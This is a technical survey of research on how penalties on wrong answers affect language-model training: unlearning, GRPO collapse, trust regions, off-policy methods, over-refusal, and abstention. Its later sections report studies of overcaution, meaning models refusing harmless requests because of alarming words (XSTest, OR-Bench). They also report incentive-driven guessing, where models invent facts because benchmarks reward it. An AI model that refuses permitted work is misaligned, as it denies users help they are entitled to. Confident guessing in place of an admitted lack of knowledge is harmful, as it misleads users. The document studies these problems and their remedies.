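The crudest penalty minimises log p, which has no lower limit. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward r, so the loss is −r log p. When r is negative, the loss falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero, and its slope with respect to p, −r/p, grows without limit. With a reward of −0.2, the slope is 20 at a probability of 1% and 2,000 at 0.01%.

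These figures overstate the effect on the model's weights. The push on the logit is proportional to 1 − p, as calculated earlier, so it stays bounded. But it never fades, and training applies it at nearly full strength each time it revisits the same example.

RIFT maximises the logarithm of an answer's probability, p, when the answer is right, but minimises p itself when the answer is wrong, so the push against a wrong answer fades as p falls. Liu and colleagues had several models answer 3,000 MATH problems eight times each, then trained each model on its own answers, with a reward of +1 for right answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. After RIFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.7 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8 after training on its right answers alone and 40.7 after DPO.

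The gain is hard to attribute to the penalties, because the run on right answers alone used a learning rate five times as high. The formula also makes their effect doubtful, because p is the probability of a whole response. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 90% has a total probability of less than one in a billion, so the penalty on it would be practically zero. Unless the method works token by token in practice, RIFT nearly ignores long wrong answers.

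### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning shows the problem most clearly because every example is negative. It aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as private records or a copyrighted book. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this but would take too much compute. The obvious shortcut is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update to minimise log p, the log-probability the model assigns to the unwanted text.

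*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that when gradient ascent is used alone, the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and it writes gibberish. Even the forgetting gets worse after a brief improvement, because it is judged against a model that never saw the data, which would give fluent wrong answers.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss without the preferred response:

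loss = (2/β) log(1 + (π/π₀)^β),

where π is the probability of the unwanted answer now, π₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β sets how quickly the penalty fades. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of log p multiplied by a weight,

W = 2(π/π₀)^β / (1 + (π/π₀)^β),

which starts at 1. Suppose β is 0.1 and training halves the probability of every token in a 50-token answer. Then (π/π₀)^β is 1/32 and the weight is 0.06, so the push has lost 94% of its strength. For a simple two-way classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore slows the drift without ending it.

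They tested both on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They started from a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that had learned about all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. A method passed if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from the answers of a model trained without those authors.

When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, some rival methods passed too, though gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then got rapidly worse. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with a retain loss (ordinary training on the data to be kept) passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. With a heavier retain loss, it also passed at 50% and 90%.

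Passing is a lenient standard, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. The result is also partly due to the retain loss. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and the model's general ability, perhaps because the retain loss preserved the form of a normal answer while NPO removed the facts.

Knowledge or behaviour that training has suppressed may remain hidden in the model. Collateral damage can also be hard to see. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that a model can keep its current skills and still lose some of its ability to learn new ones. Developers can cause this when they add further training to stop deleted knowledge from returning, because a model that barely responds to any new training won't relearn the deleted knowledge either.

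Earlier safeguards checked only what the model could already do. Li and colleagues instead simulate a later round of training on both the protected model and an unprotected copy, then penalise differences between the two on the data to be kept. Changes that the new training makes to both models are therefore not penalised. Compared with unlearning alone, this raised accuracy on new tasks by an average of 3.5 points and made the deleted knowledge less likely to return. Without the simulated training on the copy, the knowledge was suppressed about as well, but accuracy on new tasks was lower than with unlearning alone.

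### Right steps in wrong answers

A bounded loss still penalises everything in a wrong answer, including the parts that are right. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this effect in GRPO. They sampled eight attempts at each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong attempts. For each one, they made a single GRPO update, measured how the log-likelihood of the right attempts had changed, and restored the original weights before the next question.

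Deng and colleagues found that updates rewarding right attempts and penalizing wrong ones barely raised the likelihood of the right attempts on many questions. With a DeepSeek model of 1.5 billion weights, the updates made a sizeable share of the right attempts less likely. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. It is related to the displacement that DPO can cause, but includes cases where the right answer becomes only slightly more likely. It also occurred on-policy, when the model was training on its own attempts. When they removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains in likelihood on many questions were several times as large. On some questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better with the penalties.

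On the worst-affected questions, the wrong attempts tended to be nearly right or to give the right answer in the wrong format. One question was how many of the prime numbers below 30 are odd, and the answer is nine. A wrong attempt listed all ten primes correctly but left 29 off its list of odd numbers and counted eight. GRPO penalised every token in that attempt equally, including those in the correct list of primes.

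The paper traces the harm to two kinds of similarity. Penalising a token in a wrong attempt lowers the likelihood of a right one more when the model's hidden embeddings at the two positions are alike, and when its prediction errors there are alike. For each token in a wrong attempt, the score is

s = Σ α (h⁺ · h⁻),

where h⁻ is the hidden embedding at that token, h⁺ is the embedding at a position in a right attempt, α measures how similar the prediction errors are, and the sum covers every position in every right attempt. Suppose h⁺ is (2, 1) and α is 1. A wrong-attempt token with the embedding (2, 1) scores 5, and penalising it drags the right attempt down. A token with the embedding (−1, 2) scores 0 and does no such harm. In the question about primes, high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", all of which a right solution needs.

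The token-level fix, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens whose scores exceed a threshold. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens raised the likelihood of correct attempts on every question, and raised it more than removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens did.

The benefit in full training was smaller. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

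| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

Most of the largest model's gain comes from solving five more problems on one 40-problem contest, and its accuracy fell on two of the other benchmarks.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8 when trained only on correct attempts, compared with 41.1 when the penalties were left unchanged, even though dropping the penalties raised the likelihood of correct answers more. About half of that 1.3-point drop comes from one problem on a 30-problem contest, so the drop is uncertain, but there is no sign that removing the penalties helped. The likelihood of known correct answers is therefore an imperfect guide to accuracy.

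### When search agents collapse

Displacement only slows progress on mathematics questions, but it appears to do far more damage when a model uses a search engine. A search model writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. GRPO rewards or penalises everything the model wrote based on its final answer, but leaves out the retrieved text.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained four Qwen2.5 models in this way, with three or seven billion weights. All four collapsed within 300 steps. The paper divides the decline into three phases:

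- **Stagnation.** The reward rises, but right responses become no more likely.
- **Steady decay.** From about step 60 to step 120, right responses slowly become less likely while the reward is still rising.
- **Acceleration.** After about step 120, their likelihood drops sharply, the gradients grow, and training breaks down.

A developer who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong until the last phase.

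The model's first action is usually a search, and even a good search is often followed by a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues counted the first search in a wrong attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a right attempt. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a correct search, so as the model got better at searching, GRPO penalised more good searches. The first action's likelihood fell faster than the second's, and the model eventually began to write random tokens in its first action.

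Retrieved text adds to the problem. Because it differs from the model's own writing, the model assigns lower probabilities to whatever it writes next, and those probabilities fall with each round of searching. The paper argues that penalties affect unlikely responses more, making them even less likely, in a loop it calls a death spiral.

The remedy, LLDS, adds a loss whenever an update makes part of a good response less likely. It sums the changes in log-probability over one action, such as a search query. If the sum is negative, it penalises only the tokens that became less likely; otherwise it does nothing. Suppose the log-probabilities of three tokens change by +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1. The sum is −0.3, so LLDS adds a loss of 0.4 for the last two tokens.

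This kept all four models stable. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the average score of the base model with seven billion weights rose from 0.350 to 0.480, a relative gain of 37.1%. The base model with three billion weights went from 0.312 to 0.440. The paper reports this as a gain of 45.2%, but its averages give 41%. Less than half of the smaller model's gain came from the standard method, which reached 0.360. The rest came from a variant that protects the final answer less strongly, to encourage further searching. These comparisons use the best GRPO checkpoint before each collapse, so the low scores after a collapse don't inflate the gains.

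LLDS is good evidence that falling likelihood is one of the steps that lead to collapse. It is weaker evidence that shared searches start the process, because penalizing falling likelihood also limits how much the model can change overall.

### Steps that are too large

Reinforcement learning often reuses one batch of attempts for several updates, so by the last update the model is no longer the one that wrote them. Training software can add to the mismatch, because the program that generates text and the program that computes gradients may give the same token slightly different probabilities. PPO and GRPO limit the drift by clipping. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when it was generated, and stop pushing it further once this ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. The range approximates a trust region, the zone around the earlier model where updates are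 safe in theory.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) argues that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is the wrong measure for deciding which changes to clip. Clipping allows a token to fall from 99% to 80%, a change of 19 percentage points, because the ratio is 0.81. But it stops a token from rising from 0.01% to 1% because the ratio is 100, even though the change is less than one percentage point.

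To find out which updates cause collapse, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,460 MATH problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. The researchers took an unstable method without clipping and added one rule, which was to ignore penalties on any token whose probability had dropped by 0.5 or more since the model generated it. This kept training stable, but raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. Updates beyond the 0.5 limit made up at most 0.5% of the total, so a very small number of penalties seems to have caused the collapse.

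A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it started at 0.5 or higher, so the rule protects tokens the model was fairly sure of. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalising such tokens heavily can corrupt what the model knows. The experiment shows which updates are harmful but doesn't test that explanation.

The full method, DPPO, replaces the ratio with a measure of how much probability has moved. The simplest version uses the difference between a token's old and new probabilities, which is 0.19 in the first example above and 0.0099 in the second. In five larger mathematics runs, with models of up to 30 billion weights, DPPO stayed stable and learned faster than GRPO, while the methods it was compared with often became unstable or collapsed.

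In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately test the importance ratio's two functions, which are rescaling each update to correct for the age of the data and triggering clipping. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Removing the correction made almost no difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable. However, one GRPO variant, which makes smaller updates, stayed stable for 300 steps without clipping.

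They also found that training can collapse even on fresh data. If training makes only one update per batch, the model hasn't changed since it wrote the attempts, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never happens. In this fully on-policy setting, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed. This is surprising because penalties on fresh samples should fade as mistakes become rare. Other on-policy runs have remained stable. On science questions, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that strictly on-policy training with penalties alone matched standard GRPO on pass@1, whether it used 8 problems or 1,024.

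The replacement that Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose, LGPO, ignores any response whose tokens have a typical probability above 86%. Its justification is a theorem about how much a probability distribution must change, measured by KL divergence, when one option's probability p shifts by a small amount δ. The minimum is about

δ² / (2p(1 − p)).

The same shift therefore requires about 25 times as much change for an option at 99% probability as for one at 50%. LGPO stayed stable in the fully on-policy setting, and in the usual setting it scored about the same as GRPO on mathematics.

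Two further tests strengthen the case that penalizing confident wrong answers causes the collapse. Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so LGPO doesn't work merely by training on fewer responses. Training also collapsed when the researchers discarded only the confident right answers and kept penalizing the confident wrong ones. All of these tests used models with three billion weights or fewer.

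### Are likely or unlikely tokens to blame?

The two maths studies attribute collapse to penalties on high-probability tokens, while the search-agent study attributes it to penalties on low-probability wrong responses. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect also suggests that low-probability tokens are the problem, since penalising them moves probability to whichever token is already most likely.

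Differences between the settings explain part of this. Search agents read outside text that makes their own next words less likely, and in the recorded runs the probability of those words kept falling. The models in the Countdown runs rarely produced a response with a low average likelihood. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found no benefit in also blocking such responses, probably because there were so few to block.

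The age of the data also matters, because penalties often fall on very unlikely tokens when the wrong answers come from a fixed list, but seldom do when the samples are fresh.

The word "collapse" also covers opposite failures. Tang and colleagues found that extra penalties on likely tokens spread probability out, while extra penalties on unlikely tokens concentrated it. Although Qi and colleagues attribute collapse to likely tokens, they also saw probability concentrate when they loosened the clipping only of penalties on tokens with a probability below 10%. The model learned faster at first, but its outputs lost variety and the reward later fell. Training was fast and stable when they also loosened the clipping of rewards on those tokens.

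In the search agents, by contrast, probability spread out sharply before the collapse, which fits penalties on likely tokens better than squeezing. The correct first searches that GRPO kept penalising were fairly likely at first and became unlikely during training, so the same tokens could support either account, depending on when a researcher measures them. Applying the 0.5 rule to the search agents would test the two accounts directly. If it prevented the collapse, the low likelihoods would look more like a symptom than a cause.

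### Old mistakes need lighter penalties

Reusing attempts from an older version of the model, a form of off-policy training, saves compute, but those attempts contain mistakes the current model may no longer make. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the weight on these mistakes by lowering the baseline, the number that training subtracts from every reward. In the earlier example with two right attempts in eight, the usual baseline is the average reward, 0.25, so right attempts count for +0.75 and wrong ones for −0.25. Lowering the baseline to 0.15 changes these to +0.85 and −0.15. They prove that off-policy training improves the model when the baseline is below the expected reward.

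Part of the effect comes from imitation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline by a constant amounts to training the model to copy an older version of itself, because it adds the same small reward to every attempt. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the method the same way and says this imitation keeps the model close to the data. In a separate off-policy test, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an average of 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO, though GRPO did better on the three contests.

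Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) object in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that a low baseline gains stability by partly ignoring wrong answers. Their method, TOPR, gives right answers full weight however old they are. It multiplies the penalty on a wrong answer by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, capped at 1. If a wrong answer is now a twentieth as likely as when the model wrote it, the penalty has a twentieth of its original strength. They prove that the loss has a limit only if this weight can fall to zero, so any fixed minimum above zero would bring back the original problem.

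In one experiment, Llama 3 8B trained on a fixed set of its own attempts at GSM8K problems. With constant penalties, accuracy rose and then collapsed, until most responses no longer contained a readable answer. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range. TOPR did best, ahead of DPO. Training on right answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate.

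TOPR worked best when right answers carried only 10% to 20% of the total weight, whereas Arnal and colleagues advise favouring right answers. Both can be right if the danger lies in penalties that don't fade. Without tapering, old mistakes need a low weight from the start, whereas tapered penalties can start strong because they weaken as the mistakes disappear. In support of this, keeping one right solution per GSM8K problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones gave 79.6% accuracy over several rounds of training, compared with 75.4% for a random selection.

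### Choosing a cure

| Cure | What it restrains | What it leaves untreated or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded losses (NPO, RIFT) | Penalties on mistakes the model has stopped making | Still penalise right steps in wrong answers |
| Token selection (NTHR) | Penalties on tokens that right answers share | Needs right attempts at the same problem, and doesn't limit the size of an update |
| Likelihood protection (LLDS) | Falls in the likelihood of good responses | Too small a weight only delays the collapse |
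| Trust regions (clipping, DPPO, LGPO) | Movement away from the model that wrote the data | Ratio clipping does nothing in fully on-policy training, and LGPO discards about a quarter of the tokens |
| Lighter off-policy penalties (low baselines, TOPR) | Penalties on old mistakes | A low baseline discards some of what the mistakes could teach, and TOPR must store original probabilities |

For a fixed collection of wrong answers, the penalty has to shrink as those answers become less likely, so NPO or TOPR is a good first choice. When training keeps sampling from the current model, the penalty already shrinks somewhat, and a trust region helps more, preferably one based on how much probability has moved. Token selection makes most sense when wrong attempts are long and mostly correct, as they are with search agents.

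Similar methods can behave differently. TOPR caps the ratio only for wrong responses, and applies the cap to the response as a whole. Qi and colleagues instead capped the ratio for every token in both right and wrong responses, and their runs collapsed sooner than runs with no cap. They suspect that the cap weakened the signal from unlikely tokens.

Limiting the overall size of each gradient can also hide the weakness of uncapped ratios. Le Roux and colleagues found that uncapped ratios worked as well as TOPR under default settings, which include such a limit. When they loosened the limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, TOPR still improved the model, but the uncapped version made it worse, raising the share of bad solutions from 12% before training to 31% by the end.

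## Why do models trained on what not to say refuse harmless questions?

Models refuse harmless questions when safety training teaches them to react to alarming words. They also decline questions they could answer when training penalizes wrong answers too heavily relative to their confidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can have the opposite effect, producing a model that almost never answers "I don't know." All of these, along with the drop in refusals after DPO described earlier, are forms of refusal drift, an unintended change in how often a model declines to answer.

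A model may decline because a request looks harmful, or it may abstain because it doesn't know the answer. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal, and testing for it requires harmless requests that look dangerous. Testing abstention requires some knowledge of what the model could have answered. The two kinds of refusal can interfere with each other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), tuning models for safety and then for admitting ignorance substantially reduced their general ability, while the reverse order did not.

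### Learning the word instead of the danger

Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals. The refusal is technically a positive example, and training on it makes a helpful reply less likely. If every training prompt that contains "kill" ends in a refusal, a model can reduce its loss by refusing whenever the word appears.

Suppose a simple filter gives each important word a weight, starting at zero, and refuses any request whose weights add up to more than zero. Training on "kill a person" as harmful adds 1 to the weights of "kill" and "person". The filter now also refuses "kill a process", which to a programmer means stopping a program, because "kill" alone scores 1. Training on "kill a process" as harmless subtracts 1 from "kill" and "process", leaving "kill" at 0, "person" at 1 and "process" at −1. The filter then refuses "kill a person" but accepts "kill a process". Language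 models are far more complicated, but they can learn the same shortcut of refusing based on a single word if their training data contain no harmless uses of it.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this shortcut with 250 harmless questions of ten types, including questions with double-meaning words ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), questions about violence in video games and questions about private details of fictional characters. Small edits turned these into 200 harmful questions for comparison. Two annotators marked each response as a full refusal, a partial refusal or an answer. In the table below, a system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before the conversation.

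| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully or partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 99.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe context, such as how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty. GPT-4 refused a much narrower range of questions, and 13 of its 16 full refusals concerned fictional characters, whose privacy needs no protection.

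Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the models rely too heavily on particular words. The pattern of refusals fits this explanation, but they could not check it against the training data, which Meta and Mistral had not published. Training also can't be the whole cause, because removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals by more than half without changing its weights.

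In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies, most of them refusals, to 20,000 general instructions and trained three models on each mixture. Without the added examples, the LLaMA model with seven billion weights gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples was enough to make its replies much less harmful. With 2,000, about 9% of the mixture, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest.

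The model's scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but they didn't test this by adding more. They trained the model only to imitate good replies, so over-refusal can develop without any explicit penalty.

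### Do safer models have to refuse more?

By 2024, XSTest had become too easy for the best models. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated question writing. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests, then rewrote each as five requests meant to look suspicious but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models refused. It also has a separate set of 600 toxic prompts.

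Models that refuse more toxic prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates rank the models in the same order. Successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4%, 38.4% and 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but the last version also refused only 62% of the toxic ones. OpenAI seems to have raised the model's threshold for refusing without making it much better at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones.

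The GPT-4 models were an exception to this pattern, refusing about as few harmless prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo but many more toxic ones. The trade-off also varied between models when Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the toxic prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones.

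The refusal rates on the hard set are useful for ranking models, but they exaggerate how often users meet a refusal because the set contains only prompts that had already caused refusals. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set and 73% of the full set, and even the full set consists of requests written to look suspicious.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Developers now report much lower refusal rates on ordinary harmless requests. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused 0.04% of harmless requests related to child safety, compared with 0.67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It refused 0.01% of harmless requests about disordered eating. Anthropic also describes the over-refusal rate of Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model.

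These results are not comparable with those from OR-Bench, whose prompts were designed to provoke refusals. These results also cover subjects where the line between helpful and harmful answers is relatively clear. Computer security is harder, since the same code can test a system or attack it. On computer security tasks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

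Some refusals now come from filters outside the model. Claude Fable 5 has such filters for risky subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and when one is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for Fable 5 itself on requests about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the older model take over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions.

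Everyday users meet the filters less often. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model. Anthropic reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1 but deliberately kept a wide safety margin, so the filters still block some harmless uses. A biologist can therefore find the product nearly useless for work even when the model itself almost never refuses.

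### From refusing to answering safely

The most direct remedy for lexical overfitting is to train on matched harmless prompts, like the "kill a process" example above. Röttger and colleagues recommend this kind of contrast because it has helped with similar problems in hate speech detection. This training resembles the use of reworded captions that made image models less likely to reject accurate descriptions, and it probably has the same limitation of working best for the types of wording it includes.

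OpenAI changed what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, handled two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered the one phrased like an engineering problem and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which depends heavily on wording.

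Their alternative, safe completion, judges the answer. During reinforcement learning, one model scores the response's safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h · s.

A full answer to a risky chemistry question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. A refusal can also score higher if it explains itself and suggests a safe alternative. This scoring therefore encourages the model to give as much help as the policy allows, whereas a reward for correct refusals doesn't distinguish a useful refusal from a curt one.

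To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training in two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were otherwise trained the same way. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, safe completion improved safety when the intent was unclear and left it about the same when the prompt was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. Human reviewers then judged answers to a separate sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version's more helpful 30% of the time.

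Safe completion raised helpfulness by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless ones. The rating scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score even when refusing is correct, so adding safety advice to a refusal is enough to raise its score. The clearest benefit is for requests in between, where a model can answer part of the question. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that only looked risky, safe completion raised helpfulness by about half a point and was just as safe.

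OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. Other researchers have also moved away from bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change whether the model refuses, but steers the wording of refusals towards explanations and alternatives.

### When does "I don't know" pay?

Whether a model should abstain depends on how it is scored. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If a model's probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

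p − c(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The table shows this threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score for a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The model has to act on its confidence, which may be wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time but its confidence is only 70%. When c is 3, it will abstain because 70% is below the threshold of 75%, giving up an average of 0.2 points per question. A model that is right 70% of the time but has a confidence of 80% makes the opposite mistake. It answers and loses an average of 0.2 points per question. With c at 1, both models would answer, which would be the better choice for both.

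When wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models keep inventing facts. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who want high scores on such benchmarks have a reason to train models to guess.

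They propose stating the required confidence and the penalty in each test question. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which is the formula above rearranged. (They give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under different penalties, so a benchmark can't rank them fairly. When the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust its behaviour to each question.

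Current models may not adjust well enough to a stated confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that when the prompt stated no threshold, Gemma 27B, an open Google model, was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 38.6%. That is the right cut-off if a wrong answer loses 0.63 points. When the prompt did state a threshold, the model gave its own confidence only about two-thirds as much weight, relative to the threshold, as it should have.

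### Reinforcement learning that removes abstention

A penalty on wrong answers doesn't encourage a model to abstain if "I don't know" receives the same penalty. With the common rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, abstaining always earns −1, while a guess might earn +1. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward at any confidence above zero, just as it does when wrong answers aren't penalized.

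In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, all of which had answers, and then tested them on questions that had none. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Abstention also fell in the other three models.

To restore it, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, make some training problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. They replaced 10% of the training data with these problems and rewarded the model being trained for answering them with "I don't know". The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

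| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Correct on GSM8K | 90% | 85% |
| Correct on MATH-500 | 72% | 72% |
| Correct on a 2023 mathematics contest | 57% | 50% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, hardly changed with 10% and needed 30% to abstain reliably. Larger shares generally lowered accuracy on answerable problems.

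Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, partly because abstention spread from mathematics to factual questions. But all the factual questions they tested were unanswerable, so a model that declined every one would have scored 100%. The mathematics results are better evidence, since those tests included both answerable and unanswerable problems. Mislabelled examples may explain some of the lost accuracy. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's edits, about 13% did not meet their standard, and any of those problems that still had an answer would have taught the model to abstain when it shouldn't.

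### Better judgement or a moved threshold?

In refusal-aware tuning, developers find the questions a model gets wrong, replace the answers with "I don't know" and train the model on the result. One problem is that the labels stay fixed while the model keeps learning. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on the questions it already answered most reliably, and found that its accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had usually got wrong. An "I don't know" label chosen before training can therefore become outdated during training and teach the model to decline a question it can now answer.

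*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose GRPO samples one wrong answer and one abstention for a question. If the only rewards were +1 and −1, both would receive −1 and the model would learn nothing from them. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group also contains one right answer, the abstention's advantage falls to 0.

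They compared this with two-valued rewards and with R-Tuning, a form of refusal-aware tuning that labelled a question "I don't know" if the model failed it all 256 times. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without access to search. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
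|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Llama, two rewards | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama, three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |
| Qwen, two rewards | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
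| Qwen, three rewards | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

Llama declined questions at nearly the same rate after R-Tuning as after training with the three-valued reward. After R-Tuning, it was no more accurate on the questions it chose to answer, so its choice of which to decline was no better than random. With the three-valued reward, it lost about one percentage point of right answers and avoided 33 points of wrong ones. R-Tuning did better on Qwen, but the model still lost more than half of its right answers.

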